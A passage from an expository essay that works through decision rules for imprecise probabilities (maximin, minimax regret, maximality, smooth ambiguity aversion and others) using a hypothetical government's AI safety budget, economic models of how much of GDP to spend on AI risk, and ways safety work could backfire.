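This comes to 10 + 50*w* for Wait, 15 + 35*w* for Modest and 24 + 20*w* for Large. The government should wait if *w* is below 1/3, choose Modest if it is between 1/3 and 0.6, and choose Large if it is above 0.6. With a weight of 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

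For these budgets, choosing *w* has the same effect as choosing a precise credence of 0.1 + 0.5*w*, so a weight of one half gives 0.35. The government adopted an interval because it had no grounds for picking such a number, so the rule seems to bring back the original problem. Its defenders can answer that *w* expresses how cautious someone wants to be, which is a matter of values rather than evidence about AI. The rule also isn't always equivalent to using a precise credence. With Ellsberg's urn, any *w* above one half produces the common pattern of choices, which no precise credence can produce.

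### The largest regret

The minimax regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available. A budget's regret at a given *p* is

*L*(*p*) − lowest expected loss of any available budget at *p*

and the rule chooses the budget whose largest regret is smallest. At *p* = 0.1, Wait is best with an expected loss of 10, so the regrets are 0 for Wait, 5 for Modest and 14 for Large. At *p* = 0.6, Large is best with 44, and the regrets are 16, 6 and 0. No budget has a larger regret anywhere between these ends. The largest regrets are therefore 16, 6 and 14, and the government should choose Modest.

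The choice under this rule depends on both ends of the interval. Raising the upper end to 0.9 changes the largest regrets to 34, 15 and 14, so the rule favours Large by one unit. The rule also helps someone in complete ignorance, whose interval is 0 to 1. The largest regrets are then 40, 18 and 20, so the rule again favours Modest.

The rule's main fault is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth programme that costs 32 units and prevents all the harm. At *p* = 0.6 it becomes the best option, which raises the regret of Modest there from 6 to 18 and that of Large from 0 to 12. The largest regrets are now 28 for Wait, 18 for Modest, 14 for Large and 22 for the new programme. Under the rule, the government should switch from Modest to Large, although it has learned nothing about AI and doesn't want the new programme. Defenders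 of the rule can say that what a government gives up depends on what it could have had. Even so, an official who wants the Large programme can improve its chances by proposing a more expensive one.

### Permission without a ranking

Two other rules only exclude options. Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one function in the credal set. Under maximality, which Walley favoured, an option is permissible unless some single rival is better under every function. In symbols, budget *B* excludes budget *A* only if

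*L*(*p*) for *B* < *L*(*p*) for *A*, at every *p* from 0.1 to 0.6

Wait is best at the bottom of the interval, Modest in the middle and Large at the top, so both rules permit all three.

The rules differ when an option is never the best but no single rival always beats it. Suppose waste adds 3 units to the cost of Modest, so its expected loss becomes 11 + 70*p*. Modest now beats Wait only when *p* is above about 0.37, and beats Large only when *p* is below 0.30. It can't beat both, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality still permits it, because neither Wait nor Large beats it throughout the interval.

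In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast the two rules with maximin and examine the limits of comparing options in pairs, as maximality does. In this example, the two rules agree if the government can also toss a fair coin to choose between Wait and Large. The coin toss has an expected loss of 10 + 70*p*, one unit less than the wasteful programme's at every *p*, so maximality excludes the programme too.

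Either rule leaves a government free to spend nothing, 8 units or 20. Two governments with the same evidence and values could choose opposite ends of that range, and neither would be making a mistake. Improving one option may not settle the choice either. For example, the cost of the Large programme would have to fall from 20 units to below 6 before it beat both rivals at every *p* in the interval.

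Williamson objects that such rules lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that intervals are meant to represent cases where a person can't compare the options, so we should expect that a rule for intervals can't always compare them either. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, thinks that when uncertainty is severe, the most a rational person can do may be to exclude some options.

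A government still has to set a budget. It could choose among the permissible options on grounds that its forecasts don't cover, such as a promise to voters, or look for a programme that does acceptably well across the whole interval. It could also apply a second rule to the permissible options, though maximin would select Large again. With the permissive rules, it can at least see which evidence would help. Wait is no longer permissible if the lower end of the interval rises above 0.27, and only Large is permissible if the lower end rises above 0.40.

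### Penalising disagreement between models

When two people use maximin with different credal sets, it is hard to tell whether the one with the wider set knows less or is more cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate belief from caution. Their rule, smooth ambiguity aversion, weights each probability function according to the person's beliefs. It then transforms the expected value under each function and takes the weighted average. The shape of the transformation represents the person's attitude to ambiguity.

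Suppose the government gives even odds to a model in which *p* is 0.1 and one in which it is 0.6, and transforms each expected loss by squaring it. It then chooses the budget with the smallest value of

0.5 × *L*(0.1)² + 0.5 × *L*(0.6)²

The average squared loss is 0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 60², or 1,850, for Wait, 1,362.5 for Modest and 1,256 for Large, so the government should choose Large. Plain averaging favoured Modest. Squaring reverses the order because it gives Modest's loss of 50 under one model so much weight that its small loss under the other no longer makes up for it. If we raise the losses to a different power, Large wins only when that power is above about 1.46. As the power grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

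They defend the extra caution with the example of someone who consults several experts. She might guess that a particular expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed. But this guess is much less solid than knowing that a lottery ticket has a 20 percent chance of winning, so she may want to be more careful when she relies on it.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, asks why someone who can put exact weights on the models doesn't just average them. A person who follows the smooth rule may treat a 20 percent chance of getting a 50 percent chance of a prize differently from a 10 percent chance of the prize, which looks like a failure to multiply. Marinacci replies that one stage involves our ignorance of which model is right and the other involves randomness in the world, and that a person may reasonably dislike the ignorance more.

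Even if that reply succeeds, a government with only an interval can't use the rule, because it has no weights to put in. The choice still depends on the weights after squaring, since Large beats Modest only if the model with *p* = 0.6 gets more than about 38 percent of the weight. The rule suits a government that can say how plausible each model is but doesn't want to rely only on the average.

### Letting the stakes set the width

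Under maximin, someone who knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn is as cautious about a $1 bet as about a $1 billion bet. Hill thinks this is a mistake, and proposes that when more is at stake, people should need more confidence in a belief before relying on it.

Hill formalizes this with nested credal sets, attaching more confidence to the wider ones. A person judges how much is at stake in each decision, and the stakes determine which set she uses. She then applies an ordinary rule, such as maximin or maximality, to that set. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) gives an early version of the theory.

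Suppose the government's best judgement is that *p* lies between 0.30 and 0.38, but it is confident only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.6. For a minor decision it can use the narrow interval, where Modest is the best option at every value, so all the rules described so far recommend it. For a major decision it has to use the wide interval, where maximin recommends Large and maximality permits every option. If a national budget for AI safety counts as a major decision, Hill's theory does not resolve the disagreement between the rules. It helps more with small decisions, such as whether to fund a single research grant.

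People can be more cautious at higher stakes without exposing themselves to a guaranteed loss. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, because that is the ticket's expected value if only 10 balls are black. She might pay far more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on the same condition. Hill shows that nobody can use such prices to guarantee her a loss, provided that she accepts at low stakes any odds she accepts at high stakes.

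The theory also lets scientists say how confident they are in each range, while politicians decide how much confidence a decision needs. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, illustrates this with the IPCC's estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC has high confidence that sensitivity is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A planner might rely on the second estimate for a minor project but not for a major sea wall.

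It is less clear what counts as one decision. If a government divides its safety budget among a hundred small agencies, each may use the narrow set and choose Modest, but a single ministry with the whole budget would use the full set and, under maximin, choose Large. Someone would have to decide whether to measure the stakes by each agency's share of the budget or by the total.

The table compares the results for the safety-budget example. Every row uses the full interval of 0.1 to 0.6 except the low-stakes row and the smooth rule, which uses two weighted models.

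| Rule | Wait | Modest | Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 60 | 50 | 44 | Large |
| Hurwicz, weight of 1/4 on the worst case | 22.5 | 23.75 | 29 | Wait |
| Hurwicz, weight of 1/2 | 35 | 32.5 | 34 | Modest |
| Hurwicz, weight of 3/4 | 47.5 | 41.25 | 39 | Large |
| Minimax regret | 16 | 6 | 14 | Modest |
| E-admissibility | permitted | permitted | permitted | Any |
| Maximality | permitted | permitted | permitted | Any |
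| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared losses | 1,850 | 1,362.5 | 1,256 | Large |
| Hill's nested sets with maximin, low stakes (0.30 to 0.38) | 38 | 34.6 | 35.2 | Modest |
| Hill's nested sets with maximin, high stakes | 60 | 50 | 44 | Large |

Only an optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule requires the government to wait. The choice between Modest and Large depends on the rule, but choosing the wrong one adds fairly little to the loss. Large loses at most 9 units more than Modest (when *p* is 0.1), and Modest loses at most 6 units more than Large (when *p* is 0.6). These figures depend on treating the harm and the effectiveness of each programme as known.

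### Plans that reverse themselves

Elga's pair of bets showed that people with intervals can have trouble with choices that come one after another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue more generally that if the common pattern of choices in Ellsberg's problem is rational, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They criticise any theory in which people can rank all their options and dislike ambiguity, including maximin and smooth ambiguity aversion. They do not address minimax regret or theories without a complete ranking.

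One of their examples uses Ellsberg's urn. A player who follows maximin prefers the bet on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning $100, to the bet on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Now suppose someone draws the ball and tells her whether it is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins $100 either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between betting on red and betting on black.

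Before the draw, her best plan is to bet on black, because she then wins if the ball is black or yellow, and she knows the probability of that. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Under maximin she now prefers red, so she abandons her plan.

If she doesn't foresee this, she can waste money. Suppose she can have the simple bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 for a version that lets her choose after the news. Her plan makes the second version worth $66.67, while the simple bet might be worth only $33.33, so she pays. After the news she switches to red, which leaves her with the bet she could have had for free, and she is $1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

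If she does see it coming, she should be willing to pay up to $33.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow. Without the news, she can bet on "black or yellow", which she values at $66.67. With it, she will end up betting on "red or yellow", which she values at $33.33.

She could also resolve to stick to her plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that she will then let money she has already spent affect her choices. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she buys a $20 upgrade in advance. Her best plan is to bet on red without the upgrade and on black with it. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining bets are the same either way, but her choice still depends on whether she bought the upgrade.

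They conclude that Ellsberg's pattern is a mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may have fixed the odds, so people learn to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, and then apply this habit to an urn that nobody has any reason to rig. Hill accepts that rules of this kind have difficulty with choices made in stages, but thinks precise probabilities do worse because they ignore how little evidence may lie behind them.

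### Paying not to know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise credences never has a reason to pay to avoid free evidence, as long as learning it doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. If she learns the evidence first, she can choose the best option for each thing she might learn. Her expected result is then at least as good as if she had chosen one option in advance. The government torn between two models gained in this way from finding out which was right.

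In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) examine what happens to Good's result when people hold intervals. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on the marble wins 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white.

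A person who doesn't know which urn the coin selected gives black a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 to her. If she learns which urn it is, her probability for black dilates, as in White's coin game, to an interval of 0 to 1. The bet is then worth anything from −1 to 3, so under maximin she turns it down and gets 0. She should therefore be willing to pay any amount below 1 not to find out which urn it is.

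You can think of her credal set as a committee. One member is sure all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure they are all in the second. Each would want to know which urn it is if they could decide alone whether to bet. But both know that once they learn the urn, they will disagree about the bet, and that under maximin the committee will refuse it. They therefore agree to pay not to find out.

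Under maximality, the committee may take the bet or refuse it after learning which urn it is. For the member who thinks the first urn has all the black marbles, learning is worth 1.5 if the committee bets only on that urn, but −0.5 if it bets only on the other one. Paying a small fee for ignorance is worth slightly less than 1. Because this is between −0.5 and 1.5, this member can't say that ignorance is better, and the committee may choose to learn. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires people to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits them to. E-admissibility never requires it either. They argue that no plausible rule for intervals does better, and that we should ask only that a rule never require paying for ignorance.

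Critics of intervals will probably still object that maximality permits a government to pay to avoid evidence. But a government that follows maximality can adopt a standing policy of never refusing free evidence without ever violating the rule. Maximin can rule out that policy, because it sometimes requires a government to pay to cancel a free study of AI progress when it expects the results to make it too cautious. That is a good reason to prefer the permissive rules, even though they don't select a budget.

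### Updating without reversals

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for AI alignment research, avoids reversals by changing how people learn. Kosoy explained it in an AXRP podcast interview (2021). It is meant for an agent whose environment may not match any hypothesis it can consider. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory replaces credal sets with infradistributions, which are more general. Like maximin, it judges plans by their worst case.

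The usual way of updating a credal set discards the possibilities that the evidence has excluded, while infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of what the agent would have received in them. In the staged version of Ellsberg's bet, a player who hears that the ball isn't yellow would still count the $100 she would have won if it had been. Betting on black is then worth $66.67 under every probability function in her original set, while betting on red might be worth only $33.33, so she bets on black, as she had planned.

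Her choice now depends on a prize she knows she can't win. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have bet on red after the same news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would object, because they think only facts should change what people believe. The method suits a learning system whose designers judge it by how well its original plan works out. A government has less reason to stick to the plan it made before the evidence came in.

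## Does caution call for more safety investment or less?

Caution can call for more spending on AI safety or less, depending on what the government is uncertain about. A government that follows the maximin rule chooses Large if it knows how well each programme works but the probability of danger, *p*, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. If it instead knows how likely the danger is but is unsure how well the programmes work, it spends nothing under the same rule.

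To see why, suppose that each programme provides only a fraction *k* of its intended protection. Modest still costs 8 units but now prevents 30*k* units of harm if transformative AI arrives, and Large still costs 20 but prevents 60*k*. With *p* fixed at 0.5, the expected losses are 50 for Wait, 58 − 15*k* for Modest and 70 − 30*k* for Large. The table shows what happens if the government can't rule out any value of *k* between 0 and 1.

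| | Loss if *k* = 0 | Loss if *k* = 1 | Highest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Modest | 58 | 43 | 58 | 8 |
| Large | 70 | 40 | 70 | 20 |

A government using maximin would choose Wait, and one using minimax regret would choose Modest. A government that treated all values of *k* as equally likely would use the average, 0.5, and would also choose Wait, but only by a margin of half a unit.

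Under maximin, the government prepares for the least favourable case, which depends on what it doesn't know. If it doesn't know when AI will arrive, the least favourable case is that AI probably arrives soon, when protection is worth most. If it doesn't know whether the programmes work, the least favourable case is that they achieve nothing. When both are unknown, with *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 and *k* from 0 to 1, the highest losses are 60 for waiting, 68 for Modest and 80 for Large, so the government should wait. Fear of early arrival can justify paying for the programmes only if there is evidence that they work. Modest becomes the best choice under maximin once the government is sure that *k* is at least 0.44, and Large once it is sure that *k* is at least 0.67.

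*Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Heal, Flammer and colleagues, 2025) describes an investor in the same position. She can put money into a conservation project abroad or earn a risk-free 0.9 per unit at home. The project's local return and the exchange rate could each be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. If she treats all values as equally likely, she expects 1.0 per unit from the project and puts at least some money into it. Under maximin, she assumes the worst case of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is less than 0.9, so she invests nothing in the project. Heal and colleagues suggest that public guarantees could attract such investors by raising the lowest possible return. A trial that ruled out low values of *k* would likewise raise the lowest possible return on a safety programme.

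### How much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what a whole country should spend. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the danger from AI and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

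*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u* is the satisfaction that consumption brings, *V* is the value of the life still to come, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending a little more means consuming less now but makes survival more likely. At the best level of spending, the two effects balance:

*u*′(*y* − *x*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the satisfaction lost with the last dollar spent, and the right side is the expected gain from the reduction in risk that it buys. Jones rearranges this condition to find *s*, the share of income to spend:

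*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *v*

In this version, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is around 180. If the risk is 1 percent and *η* is only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of income.

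For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how spending reduces the risk. He assumes that

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* exp(−*αx*))

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and *α* measures how quickly spending works. The exponential term means that the first dollars do the most good. The table lists the main values.

| | Baseline | Range in simulations |
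|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (*δ*₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP on safety would cut the risk only from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, as Jones said in a talk in August 2025. Even so, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if the risk is 1 percent but spending could remove only a fifth of it. These figures count only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent.

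The optimal level of safety spending in the model can also be zero. This happens when the first dollar spent on safety adds expected life worth less than the consumption given up, for example if the baseline risk is ten times smaller or spending is five times less effective. Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending was zero in about a third of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent, and it averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

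The planner in each simulation knows the true values, so the 8.1 percent figure is an average of what many well-informed planners would spend, not advice for someone who doesn't know those values. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, with everything else at the baseline. A planner who knew the risk would spend nothing if it were 0 and 23.2 percent of GDP if it were 2 percent, for an average of 11.6 percent. But a planner who doesn't know faces an average risk of 1 percent, and by Jones's formula should spend 15.8 percent. The formula gives the same answer if she is also unsure how much spending could reduce the risk, provided that the two unknowns are independent and she treats all values in Jones's ranges as equally likely.

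### Lashkari's question

That planner averages over what she doesn't know. In his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari asks what would happen if she were averse to ambiguity. He writes down a maximin version of the problem but doesn't solve it. The answers below are calculations from Jones's formula, not results that either economist reported.

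If only the size of the risk is ambiguous, from 0 to 2 percent, the worst case is 2 percent however much the planner spends. She should therefore spend what Jones recommends for a known risk of 2 percent, which is about 23 percent of GDP, or nearly one and a half times the baseline.

Now suppose she knows that the risk is 1 percent but can't rule out that spending has no effect on it. In the least favourable case *φ* is zero, so she should spend nothing, because any spending would reduce her consumption without making her safer. The same would be true if the risk were 50 percent, because even spending 20 percent of GDP wouldn't reduce it.

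Minimax regret gives spending of about 12 percent of GDP whether the risk is between 0 and 2 percent and half of it is removable, or the risk is 1 percent and the removable share is unknown. Regret is a comparison between levels of spending, so it depends only on how much risk spending could remove. In both cases, that is between zero and one percentage point.

The range for *φ* in Jones's simulations starts at zero, so a planner who treated all his ranges as a credal set and followed maximin would spend nothing, although average spending in the simulations is 8.1 percent of GDP. Only modest evidence would change her decision. If the risk might be as high as 2 percent, she should start spending once she is sure that at least about 6 percent of it is removable. If she is sure that at least a tenth is removable, she should spend 5.9 percent of GDP. The safety-budget example requires much stronger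 evidence because the government must fund a whole programme, whereas Jones's planner can start with a small amount, and the first spending is the most effective.

It isn't clear that anyone has even that modest evidence. Lashkari points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined and suggests that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would involve. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how companies develop AI, so a planner may not be able to choose safety spending separately from the pace of progress. Under maximin, such doubts about the remedy weaken the case for safety investment more than other doubts do.

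### Making disaster less likely

Economists studied ambiguity aversion and prevention long before applying that work to AI. They distinguish self-insurance, which limits the damage from a bad event, from self-protection, which makes the event less likely. For a house fire, sprinklers are self-insurance and safer wiring is self-protection. The programmes in the safety-budget example are self-insurance, because they limit the harm that transformative AI does if it arrives, while spending in Jones's model is self-protection, because it makes extinction less likely.

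Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, study self-insurance and self-protection using smooth ambiguity aversion. They show that an ambiguity-averse person will always pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one to eliminate a risk, since this also eliminates the ambiguity. She will typically pay more for self-insurance too. But under some conditions she will pay less for self-protection, even though she is more worried about the accident.

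An ambiguity-averse person acts like someone with a more pessimistic estimate of the accident's probability. Consider safer wiring that lowers the chance of a fire by one percentage point, however likely the fire was to begin with. Pessimism doesn't make that reduction more valuable to her, but it does make the wiring seem more expensive. She has to pay for it whether or not there is a fire, and she will miss the money more if there is one, because she will be poorer. The more likely she thinks a fire is, the more she expects to miss the money.

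This argument doesn't apply to extinction, because money is worth nothing to people once they are dead. In a 2010 paper on the value of a statistical life, the economist Nicolas Treich, one of the three, had found that ambiguity aversion makes people willing to pay more to reduce a risk of death, as long as an extra dollar is worth more to them alive than dead.

The timing of the investment also matters. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, considers someone who invests in protection one period before the danger arrives, like a young person who exercises to avoid a heart attack in old age. She makes the effort while she is still healthy, so pessimism about the heart attack doesn't make the effort seem greater. Ambiguity aversion then increases how much she invests, provided the precaution doesn't add to the ambiguity and she becomes less averse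 to ambiguity as her prospects improve. If her aversion stays constant, it doesn't change the amount. Jones's planner also invests in advance, so Berger's result fits AI better than the wiring result does.

The form of protection can matter more than either. Arthur Snow found in 2011 that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection when the effort cuts the probability of disaster by the same proportion in every scenario. Suppose two equally credible models put the risk from AI at 4 percent and 12 percent. One programme would halve the risk, leaving 2 or 6 percent. Another would subtract four percentage points, leaving 0 or 8 percent. Both leave an average of 4 percent, so a planner who considers only the average is indifferent. An ambiguity-averse planner prefers the first programme because it leaves a smaller gap between the two estimates. If she squares the percentages before averaging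 them, as the government did with its losses under the smooth rule, she gets 20 for the first programme and 32 for the second.

A programme can also widen the gap between the models' risk estimates. One that worked only if AI was fairly easy to control might cut the 4 percent to 0 and leave the 12 percent unchanged. Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion discourages self-protection more when the effort itself increases ambiguity. The same happens when *k* is unknown, because the government starts with a known danger, and funding a programme of unknown worth makes the remaining danger ambiguous. If safety methods that succeed on weaker AI systems fail on much more capable ones, the most cautious planners will have the least reason to fund them.

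Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave like this. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports that when participants couldn't buy insurance, they invested less in precaution if the probability of a loss was ambiguous than if they knew it. When insurance was available, greater ambiguity made them more likely to buy it. But the participants would survive any loss, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people would or should respond to a risk of extinction.

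### Paying to remove the risk entirely

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that humanity spends far too little on AI safety. It considers how much consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky future with transformative AI into one that is certain to go well. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, which kills everyone at once, and a further 1 percent chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, she would give up 87.5 percent.

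The second figure is so high partly because she has so much to lose. It is based on the assumptions that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year forever and that the satisfaction from consumption keeps rising without limit. Even with much less optimistic assumptions, people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction.

But willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't show what to spend on partial, uncertain safety. A homeowner might give up half her income to be sure her house will never burn down, and still be right to refuse a £50 smoke alarm that may not work. Growiec and Prettner's planner is buying a remedy for which *k* is certain to be 1. No such remedy is available, so their figures measure how much is at stake, and a government would still need an estimate of effectiveness to set a budget from them.

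They also consider a planner who can decline to build transformative AI. With their preferred assumptions about risk aversion, she would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28 percent. If satisfaction can rise without limit, she would accept up to 45 percent. Her decision therefore depends heavily on her attitude to risk, even when the odds are known. Their illustrative "radically agnostic" scenario gives even odds at each of four steps and arrives at a 19 percent chance of doom, which is between those two limits. That figure comes from the same method of counting steps that made the survival stories so sensitive to how people divided them.

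Under maximin, someone who doubts both the safety of AI and the value of safety research should refuse to fund the research, but she could still favour holding AI back, since that doesn't depend on the research working. Jones's planner can't choose this because Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway. A single government may be in much the same position if other countries would develop AI without it.

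### The outcome or one's own difference?

So far, caution has meant guarding against a bad outcome, but a government might instead want to avoid making things worse than if it had done nothing. With *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 and fully effective programmes, Large reduces the expected loss by 60*p* − 20 compared with Wait, so it could leave the country between 14 units worse off and 16 units better off. For Modest, the range is from 5 worse off to 10 better off. Wait makes no difference by definition, so a government that applies maximin to the difference it makes should wait.

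Both governments use the same interval and prepare for the worst case, but one measures the final loss and the other the change from doing nothing. The table compares them for each kind of ambiguity.

| What is ambiguous | Maximin on the outcome | Maximin on the difference from Wait | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (*p* from 0.1 to 0.6) | Large | Wait | Modest |
| Effectiveness (*k* from 0 to 1, with *p* at 0.5) | Wait | Wait | Modest |
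| Both | Wait | Wait | Modest |

Officials may have good reasons to care about the difference their own decisions make. They are spending other people's money, and voters may blame them more for an expensive programme that wasn't needed than for a danger they failed to reduce. But a government that reasons this way has to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose it already funds the Large programme and is considering cuts. Cutting back to Modest could leave the country 6 units worse off than keeping Large, and cutting back to Wait could leave it 16 units worse off. By this reasoning, the government should now keep Large. Two governments with identical beliefs and values would therefore choose opposite budgets because they spent different amounts last year.

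The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticise this kind of caution in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*. They hold that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, and that someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes can act against that desire, even when she knows all the odds.

Suppose a donor thinks two theories are equally likely. Her current grant will save 10 lives if the first theory is true and none if the second is. If she moves the grant, it will save none if the first is true and 11 if the second is. Moving it replaces an even chance of saving 10 lives with an even chance of saving 11, so anyone who cares only about how many people live should move it. But moving it would save either 10 fewer lives or 11 more than leaving it alone. If she is cautious enough about making things worse, she will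 leave it where it is.

Donors who reason this way can also do badly as a group. For example, 1,000 donors might each have to choose between preventing one unit of harm for certain and taking a one in ten chance of preventing 20. If they all chose the certain option to be sure of making a difference, they would prevent 1,000 units in total. If they all took the chance and their projects succeeded or failed independently, they would prevent about 2,000 units, and almost certainly more than 1,500.

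This second argument is weaker for AI safety, where projects often rest on the same assumptions and could all fail together. A thousand grants for one method of controlling AI are closer to one large bet than to a thousand small ones. Someone who cares only about the outcome could therefore reasonably be cautious, but she should consider the risk to the overall outcome rather than to her own share of it.

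The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a more favourable view of caution in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* She argues that aversion to risk or to ambiguity can be a good reason to divide donations among several charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one. Suppose two safety projects rest on rival theories of how AI could go wrong, and exactly one theory is right. Each unit of money prevents 2 units of harm if its project's theory is right and none otherwise. A donor with 10 units of money and a credence of 0.55 in the first theory should give everything to the first project, where she expects to prevent 11 units of harm, compared with 9 from the second. If her credence is instead an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, giving everything to either project would prevent between 6 and 14 units of harm in expectation. Giving 5 units to each prevents 10 units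 of harm for certain, so under maximin she should divide her money equally.

That is the cautious choice if she considers only the effect of her own money, or if other donors already support the two projects equally. But suppose those donors have given 1,000 units to the first project and nothing to the second. The worst case for the world is then that the first theory is probably wrong. If she is cautious about the outcome for the world, she should give all 10 units to the second project, even though her gift might achieve nothing.

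## What if safety work could make things worse?

So far, the worst a safety programme could do was waste its money. But some safety work might increase the danger. In that case *k*, the fraction of the intended protection that a programme provides, is negative. Suppose the government can't rule out any value of *k* from −0.5 to 1. At −0.5, Modest adds 15 units of harm if transformative AI arrives, and Large adds 30.

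With *p* at 0.5, the expected losses are again 50 for Wait, 58 − 15*k* for Modest and 70 − 30*k* for Large. Wait is best when *k* is below about 0.53, Modest from there to 0.8, and Large above 0.8.

| | Loss if *k* = −0.5 | Loss if *k* = 1 | Highest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Modest | 65.5 | 43 | 65.5 | 15.5 |
| Large | 85 | 40 | 85 | 35 |

E-admissibility and maximality permit all three budgets. Maximin requires the government to wait, as it did when *k* couldn't fall below 0. Minimax regret favoured Modest in that case but now favours Wait, as it does whenever the government can't rule out values of *k* below about −0.13. At that value, Modest would add only 4 units of harm.

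### How a precaution might backfire

Safety research can make AI systems more useful, which may lead to more dangerous ones sooner. A common example is training language models on human feedback. Researchers worried about safety helped develop this method to get AI systems to do what people intend. Companies then used it to build popular chatbots, whose success attracted money for larger models.

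In the safety-budget example, Modest could provide all its intended protection and still be worse than waiting if it also sped up AI enough to raise the probability of arrival within ten years from 0.5 to more than 0.6. For Large, the threshold is 0.75. Defenders of the research can reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to find such a method anyway, and that it also made models less likely to give dangerous answers. The size of the speed-up is hard to measure because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the research.

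A ban on more powerful AI could make things worse if it collapsed. While it lasted, researchers would have no new systems on which to test oversight methods, and some developers might continue in secret. Powerful AI might then arrive with oversight further behind than if there had been no ban. But a ban could exempt oversight research, and researchers still have a lot to learn from existing systems. Even a ban that collapsed after five years might give them most of that time to study those systems.

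A pause by one company or country could hand the lead to less careful developers. This risk depends largely on the size of the lead. A careful developer who is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be first, but one who is three months ahead will fall behind. Even then the pause might do some good, because rivals who mostly copy the leader would slow down too.

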